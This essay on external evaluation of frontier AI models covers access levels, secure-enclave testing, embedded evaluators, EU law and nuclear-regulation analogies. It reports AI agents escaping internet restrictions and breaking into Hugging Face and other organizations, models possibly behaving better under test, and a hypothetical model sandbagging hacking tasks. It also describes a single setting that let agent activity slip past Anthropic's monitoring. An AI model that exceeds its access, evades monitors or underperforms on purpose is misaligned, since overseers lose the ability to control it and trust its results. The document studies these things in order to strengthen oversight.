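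A company can choose to give outside reviewers very little access. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was some reassurance, but METR could not check the claim without seeing those results.

Anthropic gave METR more access when it reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in October 2025. According to METR, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the company had framed the questions. Reviewers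 can find such problems by reading the argument instead of testing the model. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report.

Reviewers also need time to adapt their tests, correct mistakes and repeat surprising results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But outside reviewers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but may be too short to build new ones for an unexpected ability.

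Charnock and colleagues combine the three limits into a scale that companies could use to describe what they offer:

| Access level | Model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly summaries, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Adds test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large increases in ability |
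| 3 | White-box | Adds full internal test reports and details of training data | More than 20 business days | Decisions about release that depend on the evaluation |

They thought developers could already offer the second level without much security risk. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. But they relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement.

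### Ways to examine a model without holding its weights

Outside reviewers usually send prompts through an API, a connection between two computer systems. The developer runs the model on its own servers and returns the answers, and the weights never leave those servers. The developer can also return token probabilities or even activations, so this method isn't limited to black-box work.

However, the reviewer has to send the test questions to the company being tested. If the questions get into later training data, even by accident, the next model may do well because it has seen them. The reviewer also has to trust the company to pass on the model's real answers. In their second task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that substituted the model's answer to a different input, and their auditors detected this best when they could see the model's internals.

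A company can instead bring reviewers to its offices, where they use its computers and talk to its staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

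The researchers had so much material to read in six days that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The short review period made their access to the material much less valuable.

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets with hardware. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's operator should be unable to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

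1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognize its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it.
4. The developer and the reviewer each compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If it matches, they send in the weights and the test questions over encrypted connections.
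5. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

If the developer also wants to hide parts of the code that runs the model, software can check that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The reviewer then knows, without reading the hidden code, that it cannot copy the questions.

Encryption used to make such work slow, but Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones.

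### The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced an enclave test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) called it the first test of its kind on a proprietary model of this class. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so neither side had secrets to protect.

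AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the Google model.

| Participant | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Google | The model's weights, the code to run it and the cloud computer |
| MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | Unused prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark, for AVERI's test |
| AVERI | Encryption of those prompts and staff to judge the answers |
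| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | PySyft, the software that coordinated the test |

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither reviewer could see the weights, and Google's AI division could not see the prompts or the answers. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers.

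Trask and colleagues describe the setup in their technical report and show that the procedure worked. They give no scores, so readers cannot tell how safely the model behaved or whether the result differed from that of an ordinary API test.

The protection had three gaps. Google's engineers did not have time to replace all the proprietary code that ran the model with open code, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on which software was running.

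In the pilot, Google was both the cloud operator and the owner of the model being tested. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud operator, provided that the operator and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. There is no evidence that Google looked at the prompts, but the reviewers still had to trust the company more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. A cloud operator with no stake in the result would reduce this problem.

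The pilot also did not show whether the method would work for the largest models, because it used a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 of these processors, just to hold the weights. The processors would have to exchange data over encrypted connections, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

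The reviewers only sent prompts and read answers, so this was a black-box test. A future enclave might let a reviewer run an approved program on the activations and take away a summary, but the pilot doesn't show that this would be practical or safe. The two sides would have to agree on what the program could release, because enough activations would reveal a good deal about the model.

The pilot therefore did more to protect the reviewers' questions than to widen what reviewers can learn about a model. That protection is still valuable because a government institute may be unwilling to show a company its questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Trask and colleagues found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, which better hardware won't remove.

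### Three views of what outsiders should do

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on how to give outsiders access securely. Its report, by Hurel and colleagues, draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and the views of 39 experts. The report considers reviewers from companies and independent research groups, not government regulators. Google supported the project.

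The taskforce wants developers and reviewers to adopt common terms and levels of access, agree on security standards, and revise them as they learn. It names seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the review has ended

It then rates these risks for six types of access. A reviewer who only sends queries needs different controls from one who can examine the model's internals or training data. The main principles, familiar from computer security, are that people should have only the access they need and should lose it when the work ends. This seems a sensible way to choose precautions for a review, but it doesn't settle whether a company has to allow one.

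According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, or adding skills and staff that it lacks. The Forum sees this work as a supplement to the developer's own testing. The third job is the least independent, since an assessor who fills a gap in the developer's team is partly doing the developer's work.

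Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, has a particular reason to want more than a model's answers, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo raised this possibility about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. Reviewers could investigate this further with full test transcripts or, according to Charnock and colleagues, with white-box tools.

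Apollo accepts some secrecy in return for access. Its agreement with OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

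### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, misconfigured cybersecurity tests let Anthropic's models reach the internet and break into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

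The companies also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord's steps are voluntary.

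Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic disputed this account of its position and said that its previous reviewers had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

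Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The arrangement had begun by 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

| Reviewer and company | Subject | Main limits |
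|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
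| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding results | Covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. This is close to what Amodei promised, but the ban on sharing architecture details leaves a gap, because METR probably could not study the model's internals thoroughly without knowing how Anthropic built it. Reuters doesn't mention access to the weights.

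OpenAI's program is further from Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

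A reviewer can learn which records to ask for from messages and conversations with staff. An employee might mention a test the company abandoned or a warning that managers decided not to follow up. The reviewer is less likely to hear about either if OpenAI chooses both the subject and the people the reviewer can meet. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful with its secrets, but an employee studying the same risks would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

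Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessments could still be useful. Apollo's covers whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, which a reviewer could hardly determine from the finished model alone. Goodfire's researchers will examine model internals, though the public may see only part of the results. In January, Charnock and colleagues had not found outsiders doing this kind of work on closed models.

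The developers choose the evaluators and sometimes pay them. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership under which the two companies formed a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

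METR avoids part of this problem because, according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, though they have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on the companies' goodwill for its next review.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the clearest legal power to inspect a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate risks that could have serious effects across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide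 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly mention model weights, so a developer could argue that API access is enough, and the European Commission would then have to explain why it wasn't. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use the powers in Article 92, so a group like Apollo Research has no right under it to test a model on its own initiative. Article 78 requires officials and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code.

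The EU's Code of Practice covers more ordinary outside testing, but only for developers that sign it. It calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least the first level on their scale, but acknowledge that others could interpret it differently.

American law gives reviewers less to rely on. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help the state keep track of auditors but would not by itself oblige developers to give them access. It is unconfirmed whether the bill became law, or what Illinois SB 315 provides on access and confidentiality, so anyone relying on either measure would need to check its final text.

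California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in was an attack on another company's systems, but it happened during an evaluation and did not trigger the duty to report, so the state had no report to examine under that law.

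## Which nuclear arrangements would work for model weights

Researchers have already proposed several nuclear practices for AI, mostly for inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison with the NRC. The agency stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, which the paper treats as a precedent for evaluators who stay at a developer indefinitely. The paper also cites the rule that plants must escort visitors inside protected areas, and gives 10 CFR 2.390 as an example of removing sensitive details from a public report.

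*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) borrows a different practice, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer usually writes it, an independent third party reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. RAND, a research organization, studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for lessons on protecting AI laboratories. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) rates the sensitivity of the information in different audits as high for nuclear cybersecurity, medium for finance and low for life sciences. The nuclear rating reflects the rules on safeguards information, so it is more relevant to protecting weights from thieves than to protecting a vendor's trade secrets.

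Other proposals draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar agency for AI, with access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to join. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site inspection but thought it was not yet feasible, partly because AI had no such agency and countries would fear espionage. The IAEA is a good model for checking whether countries keep an agreement, but the NRC is a closer model for reviewing one company's product because it reads secret evidence and then has to explain its decision to the public.

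The comparison below covers the NRC's procedures in more detail. Its unsourced judgements are inferences from how those procedures and current AI reviews work.

### How weights differ from a reactor design

A company that stole NuScale's fuel data would still need a licensed reactor to profit from it, and it would have to show the NRC where the data came from, which might expose the theft. Stolen weights are already a working product, so a thief can run them in private without anyone's approval. Punishing a leak afterwards may therefore be enough to protect a reactor design, but weights need controls that prevent copying.

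The size of the weights makes this easier. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, while a long report might take up five megabytes:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 5 megabytes = 200,000

If a facility limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a five-megabyte report leaves in five seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limits of this kind. Without one, an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could carry the weights out in a little over two hours. Even with a limit, someone could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive. To let findings out while keeping the weights in, the company needs to control both its network and what people carry through the door.

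Small files can contain valuable secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A description of one such improvement might take up only 200 bytes and save a rival a large part of the cost of training. A model's answers can also reveal secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to train imitations of leading models. A million answers of 4,000 bytes each would come to four gigabytes, only 1/250 of the size of the weights. Somebody therefore has to read the data that leaves the building as well as limit its volume.

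Tlaie and Farrell suggest adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can infer individual details from them. This works better for an average score than for a written explanation of why a safeguard failed.

Unlike most AI reviewers, the NRC can also refuse a license. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, explains that developers choose whether to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. It calls for the government to vet the most powerful models and block the release of any that fail. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, similarly argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety requirements, but this is different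 from requiring permission before release.

The NRC's own computer codes rely on physical laws that apply to every reactor, so the staff can use them to check a vendor's results for a new plant. Nobody has a comparable way to predict what a language model will do without running it, so an evaluator usually has to run the developer's model, often on the developer's computers. The evaluator can still bring independent questions and analysis software. AI reviewers also have the advantage of testing the finished product, while the NRC often has to judge a plant before it is built.

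Publishing an AI finding can also do harm directly. If a report includes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can use it. The reviewer could instead tell the company first and publish the details after the company fixes the flaw, as security researchers often do with software, but the company could not fix stolen copies of the model.

### Secrecy claims and who decides them

A developer and an evaluator could adopt signed, specific secrecy claims without a new law. Their contract would require a named senior executive to mark each passage the company wants withheld and explain what harm publishing it would cause. Some current terms are much looser. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information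 from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each of those grounds could cover many documents.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers provide any further information an evaluator requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason. Adopting the nuclear practice would also make a person accountable for the stated reason. A reactor vendor's affidavit is a sworn statement to a federal agency, and a knowingly false one can lead to prosecution. A private contract, however, would need its own penalty, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford to enforce.

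Claims for withholding information should also distinguish trade secrets from security risks, as the NRC does. A trade secret loses value when rivals catch up, while a weakness becomes less dangerous once the company has fixed it. If an executive marks a page only "confidential", nobody can tell when the reason for withholding it will end.

Having someone other than the company rule on its confidentiality claims is harder to arrange. The NRC's authority to overrule a vendor comes from law, while in a voluntary review the contract determines who makes the final decision. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators new to the company. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator and give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests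 that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out when publication could enable harm. The record would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each removal and any important disagreement.

Such a referee seems the best choice for difficult cases, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be commercially valuable and also explain why the model cheats. The company has a motive to withhold that fact, and the evaluator has a motive to publish it. The referee should hear from both, which would improve on 2.390, where nobody has the job of arguing for disclosure. The referee would also have to decide within days, because a dispute as long as the one over the Reed Report would probably continue after the model had been replaced.

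### Inspection and the record it leaves

AI evaluators already inspect material without taking it away. Patent lawsuits in the United States offer a precedent for this, as do the NRC's audits. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts in these lawsuits read a company's source code on the company's own secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The experts cannot remove copies, and every inspection is logged.

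METR tried on-site work at Anthropic in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The case supports letting reviewers inside, although one short pilot cannot show how often reviewers would find important problems.

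Reviewers must be sure they are seeing the real system. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. A digital fingerprint of the tested weights, which can be as short as 32 bytes, would expose the switch without revealing how the model works, but only if someone compared it with the fingerprint of the model customers use.

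Reviewers also need to know which records exist. Reuters reported that the researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A list of all the relevant records at the start would have helped them, just as an NRC audit plan names the documents the staff want to see.

AI reviews have no equivalent of the NRC's docket. A vendor cannot take back a document after the agency has relied on it, but a developer could delete the evidence behind a voluntary review unless a contract or another law prevented it. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such clauses might persuade a hesitant company to try a first review, but if they became normal, companies could publish good reviews and abandon bad ones. The evaluator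 should therefore at least be free to announce that a review began and that the company ended it.

The record should probably not include a second copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target. An outside record-keeper could hold the fingerprint, the test questions, the transcripts and the analysis code. The developer would promise to keep the weights and the software that runs them for a fixed period. The fingerprint could later prove that a saved model was the one the evaluator had tested, but it could not recreate a model the developer had deleted. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest tamper-evident logs showing who opened which files and which computations ran.

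Keeping these files creates a legal risk. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts could demand an evaluator's records too. Developers will therefore want short retention periods. But records deleted after a year would be of little use in investigating an accident that happened later.

### Public reports and a permanent committee

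Paired public and confidential reports need no special authority. The evaluator writes a complete report, removes the passages the referee has agreed to withhold, and marks the gaps in the public copy. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, stating whether any removal is material to the conclusions. OpenAI has accepted part of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's team of six may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its four months at the company.

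In the AP1000 file, the NRC removed figures from one document but left them in another. The same could happen in AI if details removed from the public copy appeared in the developer's own announcement of the model. To prevent this, one person should compare everything that either side plans to publish.

A body like the ACRS would be much harder to create. Federal law requires the committee to issue reports and its members to maintain secrecy. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, so it has the experience to do similar work, but it has no comparable legal duty to publish a conclusion about each model. The White House told companies in August 2026 that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported. Even if the government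 announced that a model had passed, the public would not know what the test required.

Developers could jointly fund a private panel and promise to let it publish, but any of them could leave after an unfavorable report. A permanent panel would be most useful for comparing companies, as ACRS members can compare reactor vendors. METR could do this to some extent because it works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would reduce the risk of leaks but also make it harder to find mistakes that developers share.

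### Access for critics

Access under a protective order depends on the law more than the other arrangements do. It works in reactor licensing because opponents can contest an application at a hearing before the plant operates, and a judge can decide what they need to read and punish anyone who leaks it. AI developers can generally release a model without such a hearing.

Critics may later get some access through lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. In such a case, a court could order the company to show evidence to the other side's experts under rules similar to those for source code. Letting those experts run experiments on the weights would go further, and it is uncertain whether a court would order that.

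Critics could nominate an expert to join a voluntary review, working under the same secrecy agreement and on the same computers as the other reviewers. That expert should be able to propose tests and ask for records, so that the developer could not choose the evidence as General Electric did in the Black Fox case.

Developers will want some control over which outsiders get access, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams. In nuclear practice, the NRC's rule on outside contractors gives a vendor no veto, but countries must consent to individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A compromise would let a developer reject a nominee for a stated reason but require it to accept a replacement, so that the critics' place was always filled.

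### A review from request to public report

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model with a trillion weights and claims that it would give attackers little help in breaking into computers. Reviewers then test that claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) and *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) both propose building outside assessments around developers' claims. This gives reviewers a definite statement to confirm or disprove.

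1. **Request.** The review team asks for the company's test results, a version of the model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, and permission to fine-tune it. It explains why it needs each item.
2. **Secrecy claims.** A senior executive signs a list of 14 passages in the company's documents that the report must not reveal. An outside referee accepts 12 and rejects two that would only embarrass the company.
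3. **Inspection.** The team works at the company's offices on the company's computers. It records the fingerprint of the weights before testing begins.
4. **First test.** The model completes 12 of the team's 100 hacking tasks, close to the company's own result. The team suspects that the model is holding back.
5. **Second test.** The team fine-tunes a copy on 200 worked examples of other tasks, and the copy completes 41 of the original 100.
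6. **Reply.** The company argues that the examples taught the model new skills. The team gives the same training to an older model, whose score rises only from 8 to 11.
7. **Report.** The public version explains that limited extra training more than tripled the number of tasks the model completed, and that the first score therefore understated what an attacker could get from stolen weights. It leaves out the tasks, the examples and the training settings.
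8. **Decision.** The company's board receives the full report and decides whether to release the model.

The test on the older model is reasonable evidence that the newer one already had much of the ability, but it isn't proof, since a stronger model may also learn more from the same examples. The public report should mention that doubt, and can do so without helping an attacker.

The tests produce 200 transcripts, one for each task before and after fine-tuning. At about 200 kilobytes each, they come to 40 megabytes.

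| Material | Size | Who can use it | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 terabyte | The team, by running approved programs | The developer's servers, for ten years |
| Test tasks and transcripts | About 40 megabytes | The team and the referee | An outside record-keeper |
| Full report | 5 megabytes | The team, the referee and the developer's board | The board's files and the record-keeper |
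| Public report | 1 megabyte | Anyone | The evaluator's website |

The company deletes the fine-tuned copy, which is more dangerous than the original. The record-keeper holds the examples and settings, so a later investigator could repeat the training on the original weights. The test tasks are harder to protect because they ran on the developer's computers. The team would have to use a secure enclave or write new tasks for the next model.

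The board can still approve the release without fixing anything. If the NRC found a similarly important problem in a reactor, it could refuse the license or attach conditions. The public report puts some pressure on the AI company, and customers or insurers might react to it, but nobody can order the company to delay the release.

### Objections from developers

Developers can argue that even a small extra chance of theft is too much, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The relative increase in risk depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 500 employees can reach the weights and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a year. Those chances add up to about 5%. Six reviewers with the same individual risk would raise the total to about 5.06%.

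This calculation favours access, but it assumes reviewers are no riskier than employees. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a small nonprofit than into a large AI company, especially if the nonprofit's staff log in from their own offices. The objection is therefore strong against giving reviewers a copy of the weights, fairly strong against deep remote access, and weaker against supervised work on the company's own machines.

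Controls on copying cannot remove what a reviewer remembers. A person who has learned how one company trains its models might later help a competitor, perhaps without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban on working for banks they have supervised. With a strong enough ban, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor. But few people are qualified to evaluate advanced models, and long bans would discourage some of them.

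Charnock and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. A company that volunteers for review may have its mistakes published or give lawyers new evidence against it, while a company that refuses avoids both. Good contracts can reduce this disadvantage but not remove it. The NRC avoids the problem by requiring a review of everyone who wants to operate a commercial reactor, so AI developers who object to the unfairness have a reason to support mandatory reviews.

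### Objections from transparency advocates

People who want more openness can object that a confidential review makes a company look trustworthy without letting the public check anything. They can also argue that evaluators will soften their reports to keep their access. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives the second objection some support. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that carried it out, told Reuters that they stood by their findings and that no other material important to their conclusions had been cut from the report. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

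The best argument for confidential review is that the alternative is often no outside review. The ACRS's work on NuScale's boron problem suggests that reviewers can improve a product using evidence the public never sees. But the committee did not need NuScale's permission to come back, whereas an AI evaluator often needs the developer's invitation. Redaction procedures don't change that. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. These measures would reduce the pressure on evaluators, but a legal right of access would help more.

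Advocates might also say that the NRC is a poor model because its rules favour secrecy. For instance, the agency doesn't have to give written reasons when it grants a request to withhold information. This is a good reason to copy only parts of the system. An AI contract could keep the named signer and the passage-by-passage claims, then add written reasons for every removal and an expiry date for each claim.

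Another answer is to avoid relying on a few privileged insiders. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger number of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. The auditors could repeat parts of a published test on the released model without access to its internals, though they may still need legal protection. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that researchers could face claims for breaking a company's terms of service, and recorded proposals for a safe harbor that would shield research into AI risks.
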